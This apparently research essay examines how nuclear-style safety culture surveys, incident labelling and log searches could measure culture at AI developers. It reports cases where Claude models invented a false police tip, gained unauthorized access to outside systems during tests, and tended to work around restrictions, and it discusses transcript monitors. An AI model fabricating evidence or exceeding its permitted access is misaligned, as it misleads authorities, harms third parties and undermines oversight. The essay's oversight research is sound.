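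This sequence does not by itself show a decline, because the number of public complaints depends both on how many employees have concerns and on what fraction of them go public. Similarly, the number of pilots' reports depends on how many events occur and what fraction are reported. AI developers have more staff and get more attention from journalists than in 2021, so complaints could have multiplied without any change in culture. Other events could reduce the number of complaints. For example, Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made some colleagues more cautious about going public.

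Testimony is most useful when it contains a checkable claim. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment team" responsible for preventing AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%. Someone with access to OpenAI's records of computer use could check that figure without having to judge whether the company's culture was good.

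### Ratings of published promises

Outside organizations also rate AI developers, and some of these ratings include culture. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organization SaferAI assessed 12 companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

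A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% for not mentioning the subject, 50% for covering it moderately well, and 75% for covering it in substantial detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of each company's governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture. Two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

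| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

The marks for risk culture, like the rest of the governance score, are based on passages in each company's framework. They don't show how many employees have raised a safety concern, what happened to those who did, or whether the others believe they could do so safely. If a company promised a confidential reporting channel and then ignored every message, its score would stay the same until it changed its framework.

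Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A company may do more than it publishes, partly because detailed promises can create legal liability. In California, a large AI developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Another company may make impressive promises to help its reputation and then break them. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes a model and its test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results.

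They also explain that their criteria cover whether a company has committed to a process, not whether the process works well. A company could score well for hiring outside auditors even if the auditors lacked the skill or independence to find anything. A high score for risk culture is therefore roughly equivalent to a good written policy at a nuclear plant. An assessor would read the policy, then interview the staff and check the repair records.

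The documents are more useful for studying how companies' commitments change over time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without clearly explaining why. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out, a change that anyone who kept both versions could notice. There may have been a good reason, but removing a standard after a product exceeds it deserves investigation.

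Several companies also judge risk partly by comparison with their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry. Britain's nuclear benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they would not reveal a decline that every company shared.

The frameworks do reveal some organizational weaknesses. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored highest on the second criterion, with 75%. A low score doesn't prove that a company lacks auditors or a risk officer. But an outsider could ask the company to name them, which is easier than asking it to prove that its staff feel free to speak.

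Ratings also vary with the evidence each rater uses. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher than Meta. Stelling and colleagues say the Index covers 33 indicators in six areas, and they attribute the different rankings to its use of broader evidence, such as safety research and model cards. Research output may reflect a company's priorities, but a company can publish excellent safety research while its product teams skip tests.

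The ratings also cannot yet be compared reliably across years. SaferAI's 2024 assessment used all the documents a company had published, while the 2025 one used only the frameworks, so a change in score may reflect the change in method. The FAA similarly could not compare its 2022 and 2023 results because it had replaced its questionnaire. SaferAI now intends to keep its method fixed. Anthropic, which had the highest score in 2025, published a new version of its policy in February 2026, so its score is already out of date.

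### The 82% figure

In October 2026, a marketing firm called Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing shares in their company.

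The question, as Mousicos paraphrases it, covered any concern about "safety, capability, or accuracy", although the headline describes these as safety concerns. The 82% would include an engineer who thought a sales presentation exaggerated a product's speed as well as one who thought a model could help build a weapon. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how many people had kept quiet about danger.

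The question as reported also has no time limit, so it cannot show much change. If workers had a 5% chance of holding back a concern in any given month, 84% would have done so at least once after three years. If the monthly chance doubled to 10%, that figure would rise only to 98%. With a question about the previous month, the figure would double from 5% to 10%.

To judge whether the result applies to AI developers, readers would also need to know how many people answered, which companies employed them and how the agency recruited them. Voluntary surveys can greatly exaggerate a problem. Suppose 1,000 people see an invitation to a survey about staying silent, and 200 of them have stayed silent. If 100 of those 200 respond, but only 22 of the other 800 do, 82% of respondents will have stayed silent, compared with 20% of the full group.

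The result is therefore a reason to ask better questions, but it doesn't show how common silence is at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The figure could even be too low for a particular company if that company's most frightened employees avoided the survey.

### Surveys on other subjects

Several better-documented surveys show that researchers can reach AI workers, but none measures safety climate. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI developers, universities and civil society. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies developing human-level AI *should* do. Their answers could help in choosing questions for a safety climate survey, but they don't show whether any company follows the practices.

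Other surveys cover opinions about the future of AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the Movchan survey, 72% said they would support a pause. Anthropic polled its own staff in August 2026 about what they expected AI to achieve. These opinions don't measure safety culture, because staff could be very worried about AI in general while trusting their own managers, or optimistic about AI while knowing that their team skips safety checks.

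Two surveys at Microsoft, one of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, come closer in method to a safety climate survey. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers emailed a random sample of 8,000 developers, chosen to cover different roles, teams and regions. They used established rating scales and tested drafts on developers first. The survey took 10 to 12 minutes. But the questions were about how much of their work developers would let AI do. A safety climate survey could use the same method, with questions about whether managers fix the problems that staff report.

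The other Microsoft survey shows how difficult it can be to get answers. In August 2026, researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers to take the survey reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). An optional question asked what AI had newly enabled them to do. The published percentages imply that the analysis covers about 331 people, or 8% of those invited. Some of the others may have completed the survey but skipped this question. Still, 8% is far below the 48% who responded in the American nuclear study, and random selection doesn't remove the bias when so few of those selected answer.

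In *Prestige Tax* (April 2026), James-Hartree tried to study self-censorship directly by inviting junior staff at AI safety organizations to take a four-minute survey. James-Hartree wrote in the invitation that low rank is the strongest predictor of silence and that silence probably obstructs the flow of information. Respondents therefore knew what result the researcher expected, and people who had censored themselves had more reason to take part.

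### No published safety climate survey

Nobody appears to have published a validated safety climate survey of an AI developer. Such a survey would need questions tested for reliability, a known response rate, and evidence that its scores were related to an independent measure, such as records of failed safeguards or inspectors' ratings. Even Britain's nuclear survey has only part of this evidence.

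No AI developer therefore has a public baseline. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a survey tomorrow in which 70% of staff said managers put safety before launch dates, outsiders could not tell whether the figure had been 90% or 50% two years earlier.

AI developers may have private surveys, as Transocean and Boeing did. A developer could already have several years of unpublished results that its board has seen.

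## How would the instruments have to change for an AI developer?

An AI developer would have to adapt a nuclear questionnaire, because its staff have no control room or cooling pumps. But most of the behaviour the nuclear industry looks for has a counterpart in their work. Nearly all of that work happens on computers, so much of it leaves a record.

### The nine traits at an AI developer

The table gives one example practice for each of the NRC's nine traits, along with a record that an outsider could check. Nobody has tested whether these practices are related to safety at an AI developer.

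| Trait | A practice that would show it | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Executives postpone a launch when a model fails a safety test | Launch dates before and after each test result |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff log odd model behaviour even if it did no harm, and someone searches the log for repeats | Incident log and the age of its open entries |
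| Personal accountability | Every test that uses the live internet has a named person in charge | Register of tests |
| Work processes | Engineers complete the containment checks before a test starts | Dated checklists, compared with network traffic |
| Continuous learning | After an incident at a rival, the company searches its own logs for the same fault | Dates and results of those searches |
| Environment for raising concerns | A researcher can take a concern to the board without telling their manager | Later pay and promotion of people who did so |
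| Effective safety communication | The company and its outside testers agree in writing whether a test has internet access | Signed test plans |
| Respectful work environment | People who object to a release get a reasoned reply | Written objections and replies |
| Questioning attitude | A researcher pauses a run when a model does something unexplained | List of paused runs, with reasons |

A questioning attitude is the hardest trait to adapt to an AI developer. Reactor operators know what normal operation looks like, so an unexpected reading is a good reason to stop. Researchers who train new models see unexpected behaviour every day, and are often looking for it, so they can't stop for every surprise. The company would have to list in advance the surprises that require a pause, such as a model gaining access to a computer outside its test environment. Someone would also have to monitor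 changes to the list, because the company could gradually weaken its standards by removing one item at a time.

### Questions about events

Survey questions could similarly ask about specific events instead of general opinions. The draft questions below illustrate the approach and have not been validated.

| Usual statement | Question about an event |
|---|---|
| Managers put safety before schedule | In the past six months, did a safety test result move the launch date of a model you worked on? By how many days? |
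| We have enough time to test | When the company decided to release the last model you tested, how many of your planned tests were unfinished? |
| I feel free to raise concerns | The last time a model's behaviour worried you, whom did you tell, and how many days later? |
| Problems are fixed promptly | How many days passed between your last report of a safety fault and the repair? |
| I follow the procedures for my job | In the past week, how many times did you approve an AI agent's work without checking it? |

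Each question needs a "not applicable" option. Even then, a "no" to the question about launch dates could mean that managers ignored bad results or that there were none. The survey should also ask whether any result called for a delay under the company's written policy. If 12 of 20 such results moved a launch date one year and 12 of 40 did the next, the share has halved even though the number of delays is the same.

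Analysts would need to count each event once, because 200 people who worked on a postponed launch could all report the same delay. They could also compare the answers with the release calendar. If the calendar shows a delay for safety reasons and half the team doesn't remember it, either the question is unclear or managers never explained the delay.

Specific questions also make respondents easier to identify. If only four people tested a model, managers can tell that an answer about its unfinished tests came from one of them. An outside body could combine answers from several launches before showing them to managers, but this would remove some of the detail that makes the questions useful.

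### Labelling a real incident

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The case that drew the most attention was a false police tip. Staff had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

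Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic discovered the false tip Claude had submitted on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

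An NRC inspector would first ask whether staff should have prevented the fault and whether it was more than minor. Anthropic says the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". But NRC inspectors also consider what a fault could lead to if nobody corrected it. A model that invents evidence on one official form could do the same on a form that somebody acts on, so most inspectors would probably record a finding.

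The table applies some of the cross-cutting aspects that NRC inspectors used until May 2026.

| What happened | A likely label | Why another inspector might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Staff let a model act on random live websites | Conservative bias, if nobody had to show first that this was safe | Work management, if the plan called for a risk assessment and staff did it badly |
| The instructions didn't mention forms | Documentation, because they were incomplete | Avoid complacency, if staff assumed the model would use good judgement |
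| Anthropic didn't notice the tip for 72 days | Identification, because staff missed a fault in their own logs | Resources, if they lacked the time or software to search |
| Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding it | Resolution, if the internal review was slower than necessary | No label, if staff needed the review to establish what had happened |

Interviewers could settle some of these disagreements, for example by asking whoever wrote the instructions whether they had thought about forms. The NRC's newer practice of labelling only by area would remove the choice between conservative bias and work management, because both belong to human performance. It would not settle the label for the 72 days, because identification and resources belong to different areas.

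The police complaint about a two-month delay covers two periods with different remedies. Better log searches would shorten the 72 days when Anthropic knew nothing about the tip. A rule about when to notify outsiders could shorten the nine or ten days that followed.

None of the NRC's labels covers the model's part in the incident. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping. It explains the police tip differently, saying that Claude appears to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. An AI developer would need labels for the model's behaviour as well as for the organization's weaknesses. If investigators used only the behaviour labels, they could stop at "the model was too persistent". That explains as little as "the culture was poor", and it leaves out the people who trained the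 model, wrote its instructions and gave it access to the internet.

### What would count as a repeated theme?

How an inspector counts incidents determines whether several of them form a theme. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

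The NRC's "teamwork" label, which covers coordination between groups, fits these incidents fairly well. An inspector who recorded each incident separately would have four findings, enough for a theme under the rule in force before 2015, but one who traced all four to the same misunderstanding would have only one. Counting underlying faults is fairer, because a mistake in one test setup could affect thousands of runs.

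Late discovery is a stronger candidate for a theme. One of the four security incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only after noticing in August that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The police tip also went unnoticed until late September. Both cases fit the "identification" label and neither caused the other, but they are only two findings, and the NRC's former threshold was six.

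That threshold was designed for nuclear plants, and an AI developer would need a different one. A healthy company that averaged one finding a year with a given label would reach the threshold of three in twelve months by chance in about 8% of years. If it averaged two, it would reach the threshold in about 32% of years. Nobody knows the healthy average for an AI developer, so inspectors would have to use the first few years of findings to set the threshold.

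Assessors would also need to search for incidents equally hard at every company. Anthropic has published incidents that it found in its own records, but a competitor that never searched its records would have none to publish. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called Anthropic's disclosure encouraging but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

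### Logs as flight recorders

After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models read, wrote and did. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

An AI developer could use its transcripts as airlines use flight recorders, to estimate the reporting fraction:

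1. Define an event in advance, such as a model contacting an outside system that its test plan doesn't list.
2. Search all transcripts for such events, and have people check the ones that the software flags.
3. Match each confirmed event with any report that staff filed before the search.
4. Divide the number of matched events by the number of confirmed events.

According to Anthropic, searches of transcripts uncovered all four security incidents. If staff had reported none of them earlier, the observed fraction of incidents reported by staff was zero, but with only four events, the true fraction could be as high as about 50%.

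The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a pilot is present when an event happens, but often nobody is watching an AI model. Suppose a search confirms 1,000 events, and staff had seen 100 of them and reported 40. They reported 40% of the events they saw but only 4% of all events. If the share of seen events that staff report falls, they may have become afraid to report events or come to regard them as normal. If staff see a smaller share of events than before, human supervision is not keeping up with the amount of work. To tell these problems apart, the company would have to record who opened each transcript or received each alert.

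Searching transcripts also takes more judgement than checking whether an aircraft exceeded a set speed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered. False alarms are a problem too. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to check 9,200 extra transcripts.

Staff reports can help estimate how many events a search misses. Suppose a search confirms 80 events, staff reported 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The search found two-thirds of the events that staff reported. If it also found two-thirds of all events, there were about 120, and staff reported a quarter of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many in a second catch are marked. The method assumes that the two lists are independent.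 If conspicuous events are more likely to appear in both, the true total is above 120 and staff reported less than a quarter of it.

A company can also run new search software on stored transcripts and so judge every year by the same standard. But the software can find only what someone has set it to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that checked recent transcripts for models breaking out of a test environment or taking advantage of mistakes in its setup. The police tip involved neither, because the staff had deliberately sent the model to live websites.

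### What does not carry over

Nuclear inspectors can grade a finding because engineers can estimate how much a failed pump raises the risk of core damage. AI developers have no agreed list of hazards. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives eight illustrative categories with an acceptable probability for each, such as 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four broader categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Nobody can calculate how much the false police tip changed any of these risks. One inspector could grade it green because it harmed nobody, while another could grade it higher because the same habit would be dangerous in a more capable model.

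There are also too few leading AI developers to repeat Morrow and colleagues' comparison of 63 nuclear sites. Researchers could compare teams within a company instead, but teams share executives, computer systems and launch dates, so they are not independent in the way separate power plants are.

Fast growth makes a company's average score harder to interpret. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half its employees have been there for less than a year and can't say whether practice has changed. The company could report results by length of service, but the group of earliest employees would eventually be so small that their answers might identify them.

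Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company. If an employee has shares worth $2 million and a leaked survey lowers the price by 5%, they lose $100,000. Anonymity protects people from retaliation but not from this loss. One answer among thousands hardly affects the result, so probably few people would lie to protect their shares. Employees seem more likely to overrate the company's safety without meaning to, because it is uncomfortable to believe that a company is reckless when most of one's savings depend on it.

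The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear plant. They can sit in on meetings and notice problems that nobody writes down. AI developers have no resident inspectors, so outsiders depend mainly on what companies publish and what employees disclose.

The most serious gap in these instruments may be that they don't cover the work of AI agents. Suppose staff used to make 1,000 safety-related decisions a month, such as whether to rerun a failed test, and agents now make 800 of them. A staff survey would cover only the remaining 200, so its score could stay level while the agents' decisions got worse. Giving the questionnaire to the agents would not help much, because their answers about what they would do are weak evidence of what they do.

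The company could instead put its agents in a fixed test situation, such as a failed check just before a deadline, and count how often they stop. It could also track how much of the agents' work a person reads before it takes effect. Both measures would need to include agents that staff run for themselves, some of which may be outside central monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that after the police tip, Anthropic said it was moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure".

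### The EU's risk culture provision

The EU's official *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already suggests surveying the staff of AI developers. The code sets out ways for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules.

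Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the final text gives seven examples of indicators. One is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know how to do so and understand the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company responds appropriately. The other five cover leaders' communication, freedom to challenge decisions, incentives, whistleblower policy and retaliation.

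This provision is a weak requirement to measure culture. The seven indicators are only examples, so a company can keep its promise without running a survey. The provision also doesn't specify the questions, the response rate, how often to repeat the survey or what result would be good enough.

The suggested topics could also miss serious problems. Nearly all of Boeing's authorized representatives knew how to report undue pressure, but many still experienced it. The indicator about responding to reports is closer to what went wrong at Davis-Besse. An auditor could check it by tracing what happened to a sample of reports.

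The provision doesn't require companies to publish their survey results, so a company that has published none might still have run a survey without outsiders knowing.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents don't count the time a company takes to discover that its model was involved. Once it knows, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that takes 72 days to notice a breach and then reports it within five has met the deadline. The false police tip was probably not serious enough for these rules to apply, but a company could be just as slow to notice something worse. Reports must include the date of the incident, so the EU's AI Office could calculate the full delay and compare it across companies.

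### Proposals for outside assessment

Wasil and colleagues propose much stricter rules, under which a company developing high-risk AI would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits a regulator sets. The proposal applies the conservative bias on INPO's list to a whole company. The evidence would include safety culture, information security and emergency planning.

An AI developer could submit its own evidence about its culture or earn "sufficiently high scores" in an independent assessment. Wasil and colleagues take as their model the IAEA's reviews of nuclear facilities, in which outside experts watch people work, read documents, question staff and examine past decisions.

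The methods are sensible, but the evidence doesn't support using the score to pass or fail a company. At the correlation of −0.27 found in the American nuclear study, a site in the best quarter for survey scores would have about a 15% chance of being in the worst quarter for shutdowns the next year. A culture score can't show that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, but it could help a regulator decide how much to trust the company's other evidence. For example, if many employees said that failed tests often went unrecorded, the regulator should put less weight on the company's list of passed tests.

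Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, not just their models. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including records of safety decisions and of how the company divides its computing power. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

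Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as slow to change, and the proposal includes a periodic in-depth assessment of it. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as system settings. Culture may change faster at a company that doubles its staff in a year, so the interval between assessments should probably depend on how fast the company grows.

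Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Ruling out deception may be especially difficult for culture, because auditors can't verify that a frightened employee has told the whole truth, as they could verify a log.

### Who should hold the answers?

The choice of who runs a survey affects how honestly people answer and what happens to a bad result.

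| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows the work and can act immediately | Managers can soften the questions, postpone the survey or hide the result |
| An outside auditor | Can compare answers with confidential records | Depends on the company for its fee |
| An industry body | Can ask the same questions at every company | Its members may prefer questions that make them all look good |
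| A regulator | Can require the survey and order corrections | People may answer cautiously if a bad score could lead to penalties |

The auditor's dependence on its client resembles the conflict of interest at Boeing. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would use standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. People would also have to wait before leaving an AI developer to work for its auditor, or the reverse. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The company's board and executives would see the full report, regulators would see it in some cases, and the public might get only a summary. But two BP vice presidents saw the Texas City findings before the explosion, so showing senior people a report does not guarantee that they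 will act on it.

An industry body would struggle to keep its members' scores confidential from one another. In a group of three companies, any two that shared their scores could work out the third's from the published average. INPO avoids this problem because it averages scores from dozens of nuclear sites.

A regulator can offer some protection to those who report to it. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office must treat the information it receives as confidential, and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the reports go to an office that helps enforce the rules. American pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and Britain's nuclear regulator withholds attributable survey results from its own inspectors.

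The best arrangement for an AI developer is probably to give each party different access to the survey. A university could collect and keep the individual answers, as in European air traffic control. Managers would receive results for large groups, while the board and the auditor would receive the full analysis. The regulator would not see the scores, but it would learn whether the survey took place, how many people responded and what the company promised to correct, and could then check the corrections.

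The regulator could then miss several years of falling scores, as it could in Britain. To prevent this, the audit contract could require the auditor to tell the regulator about any fall larger than an agreed amount. This would give managers a reason to fear a low score, so the agreed amount should be large enough that ordinary variation rarely triggers a warning.

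## Could repeated measurement reveal drift in time?

If an auditor has to warn the regulator about any large fall in an AI developer's survey score, someone must decide what counts as large. No developer has published a safety climate score, so nobody knows how much these scores vary from year to year. The published statistics from the 2010 American nuclear survey are a rough substitute, because they show how much one workplace typically differs from another.

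### How small a fall could a survey detect?

Morrow and colleagues report a statistic called F, which was 3.71 for the overall score. F compares the actual variation among site averages with the variation that would appear if all sites were alike and their averages differed only because different people had answered. If the sites were alike, F would be about 1. The excess of 2.71 reflects real differences between sites, magnified about 46 times because each average combines about 46 people's answers. The share of the variation in individual answers that the site explains is therefore:

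(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 46) = 2.71 / 48.71 ≈ 0.056, or about 6%

The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.79 on the seven-point scale, but doesn't specify whether this is the spread of individual scores or of site averages. The calculation below assumes individual scores, because site averages could not vary that much. If they did, scores within a site would need a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the maximum for an average of 5.61 on this scale is about 2.5.

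A site then typically differs from the industry average by √0.056 × 0.79, or about 0.19 points. A fall of that size would put an average site below about five-sixths of the others.

Suppose an AI developer runs the same survey twice, with the same spread of individual scores. The standard error in the table is the typical change that chance alone would produce. "Detecting" a fall means finding a statistically significant one.

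| Who answers | Standard error of the change | A fall of 0.19 in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 different people each time | 0.05 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 40 different people each time | 0.18 | 1.1 | 19% |
| The same 40 people each time | 0.11 | 1.7 | 40% |
| The same 40 people, four times in each of two years | 0.06 | 3.4 | 92% |

The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.6 between one person's answers on different occasions. Asking the same people each time helps because their lasting differences in temperament cancel out. But the fourth row takes two years, and nobody can leave the team in that time.

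These figures are optimistic because they treat each person's answers as independent. A round of layoffs or a jump in the share price could change the mood of the whole company, and surveying more people would not average that out. If such changes typically moved the score by 0.1 points between surveys, a fall of 0.19 among 500 people would be only 1.7 standard errors instead of 3.8. The company would need several years of surveys to learn how large these changes usually are.

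Response shift, a change in people's standards, would hide more of the decline. If it hid half of a 0.19 decline, the score would drop by 0.095, which is less than two standard errors even with 500 respondents.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the score falls by 0.05, or one standard error, every quarter, no comparison with the previous survey looks alarming, but after a year the score is four standard errors below the first survey's. A company that always compares its score with the previous one makes the same mistake as NASA's engineers, who judged the damage on each flight by comparing it with the damage on the previous flight.

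### The small team that matters

Suppose 40 of the 500 respondents work in the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. If their average falls by half a point, the company's average falls by 0.04 points, less than one standard error. The team's average would have to fall by 1.25 points to move the company's average by two standard errors.

Reporting every team separately makes a false alarm more likely. If 12 healthy teams each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to have declined. The company should therefore name in advance the few teams whose work prevents the most serious harm, and watch those most closely.

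Hiring can also hide a decline. Suppose 500 employees rate their company's safety culture 5.6 on average, and a year later the same people rate it 5.4. If the company has meanwhile hired 500 people who rate it 5.8, the overall average is still 5.6. Because hiring and departures can move the average even if nobody changes their mind, the company should also report the average for people who answered both surveys.

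### Three surveys at Watts Bar

Repeated surveys recorded a decline at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. The plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. *Request for Final Action* (2017), issued by TVA's inspector general (TVA OIG), includes a consultants' review of the plant's history.

A specialist firm surveyed the staff in 2009, 2011 and 2013. Scores for safety culture, freedom to raise concerns and the general work environment fell over the three surveys. By 2013 the plant was in the bottom tenth of the industry on the first two measures. Staff also wrote 1,203 comments, 82% of them negative.

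TVA received the 2013 results in January 2014 and drew up a plan that the consultants considered comprehensive but ineffective. Over the years, it had tried to correct problems mainly through policies, procedures and new positions, while the complaints were largely about how managers behaved. In 2015 TVA switched to a survey firm with no apparent experience of nuclear safety culture, then cited the new results as a sign of improvement. One manager told investigators that a senior leader, unhappy with a survey's results, had ordered him to discipline a subordinate for not controlling how the subordinate's staff answered.

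That year, before a refuelling shutdown, a leader asked a group of about 100 people whether anyone doubted that they could finish in 30 days, and said that anyone who did should leave. A worker complained to the NRC in December. The agency had begun looking into the plant late that year because of allegations and inspections, according to its letter *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The letter is dated 23 March 2016, 26 months after TVA received the survey results.

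The surveys revealed the decline early enough for TVA to act. This decline was easier to detect than technical drift, because the survey questions were about whether people felt free to speak up, which was also the subject of the NRC's letter. The consultants also already knew the outcome. TVA's managers questioned the consultants' methods but accepted that the problem existed and that management had helped to cause it.

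TVA told the NRC that the problem was confined to the operations department. The NRC later found serious weaknesses in several other work units. TVA also had no clear rule for how far its falling score could drop before someone had to act. The NRC's inspectors criticized "a lack of clear, objective or independent criteria" for judging the plant's safety culture and thought it had probably contributed to the missed opportunities.

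### How quickly does a score go out of date?

Even a score that gives a correct warning may have a short useful life. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) compared a 2007 survey of 7,467 employees at 42 sites of a chemical company with more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before and the two years after. It calculated how much more of the total variation in incident rates between sites the survey score explained, after accounting for differences such as region and the hazards of each site's work.

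For more serious incidents, such as broken bones or damage of more than $10,000, the score explained 11% of the variation in the first month. It explained about 5% over the first three months, 2% over four and less than 1% over a year. For minor incidents, it explained between 3% and 6% over almost every period up to two years. It hardly predicted near misses, which is a reason not to rely on reported near misses as the only test of a survey. The most severe incidents were too rare to study.

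Bergman and colleagues concluded that a score stops predicting the more serious incidents after three months and recommended surveys at least every quarter. The evidence for that exact period is weak. They counted anything above 1% of the variation as meaningful, but with 42 sites and so many other variables, a score made of random numbers would explain about 2% on average. The 11% figure is too large to dismiss in that way, but it is the highest of 24 overlapping periods. In the American nuclear study, scores were also more strongly related to water chemistry in the following year than in the same year.

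Scores may also respond slowly. At the chemical sites, scores were most strongly related to problems that staff had logged over the previous 13 months. Staff seem to judge safety on a year or more of experience, so even a monthly survey might show a new decline late. This fits the finding by Beus and colleagues that past injuries predicted climate at least as well as climate predicted later injuries.

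Bergman and colleagues expect scores to go out of date faster where staff turnover is high or work moves quickly, though they had no data to test this. Both conditions could apply at an AI developer. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, or about one every three and a half months. If researchers waited a year to compare a survey with outcomes, as in the nuclear study, the company might have launched three or four more products in the meantime. The Canada Energy Regulator recommends a full assessment every three to five years, to allow time for corrections to take effect. At the same launch rate, that would mean one assessment for every 10 to 17 launches.

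More frequent surveys tire people, as the US Navy discovered when it made its survey compulsory twice a year. A company of 2,000 could avoid most of this fatigue by inviting a different quarter of its staff every three months, so that most people would answer only once a year. With full participation, each survey would have 500 respondents. The few key teams are too small to divide, so their members would have to answer every survey.

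### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a company surveys 20 teams every quarter, making 80 checks a year, and 4 of those checks are of a team in serious decline. Suppose also that the survey catches half of these declines and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks. These rates are invented, but catching half is realistic for a team of 40.

In an average year there would be two correct alarms, about four false ones, and two declines that went unnoticed. Managers who investigated every alarm would usually find nothing wrong, and after a few years they might stop taking alarms seriously.

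A second source of evidence, such as a list of overdue safety repairs, gives the company a choice. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the second source has the same error rates as the survey and that the two sources' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Declines caught, out of 4 | False alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
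| The survey alone | 2 | 3.8 | 34% |
| Either source | 3 | 7.4 | 29% |
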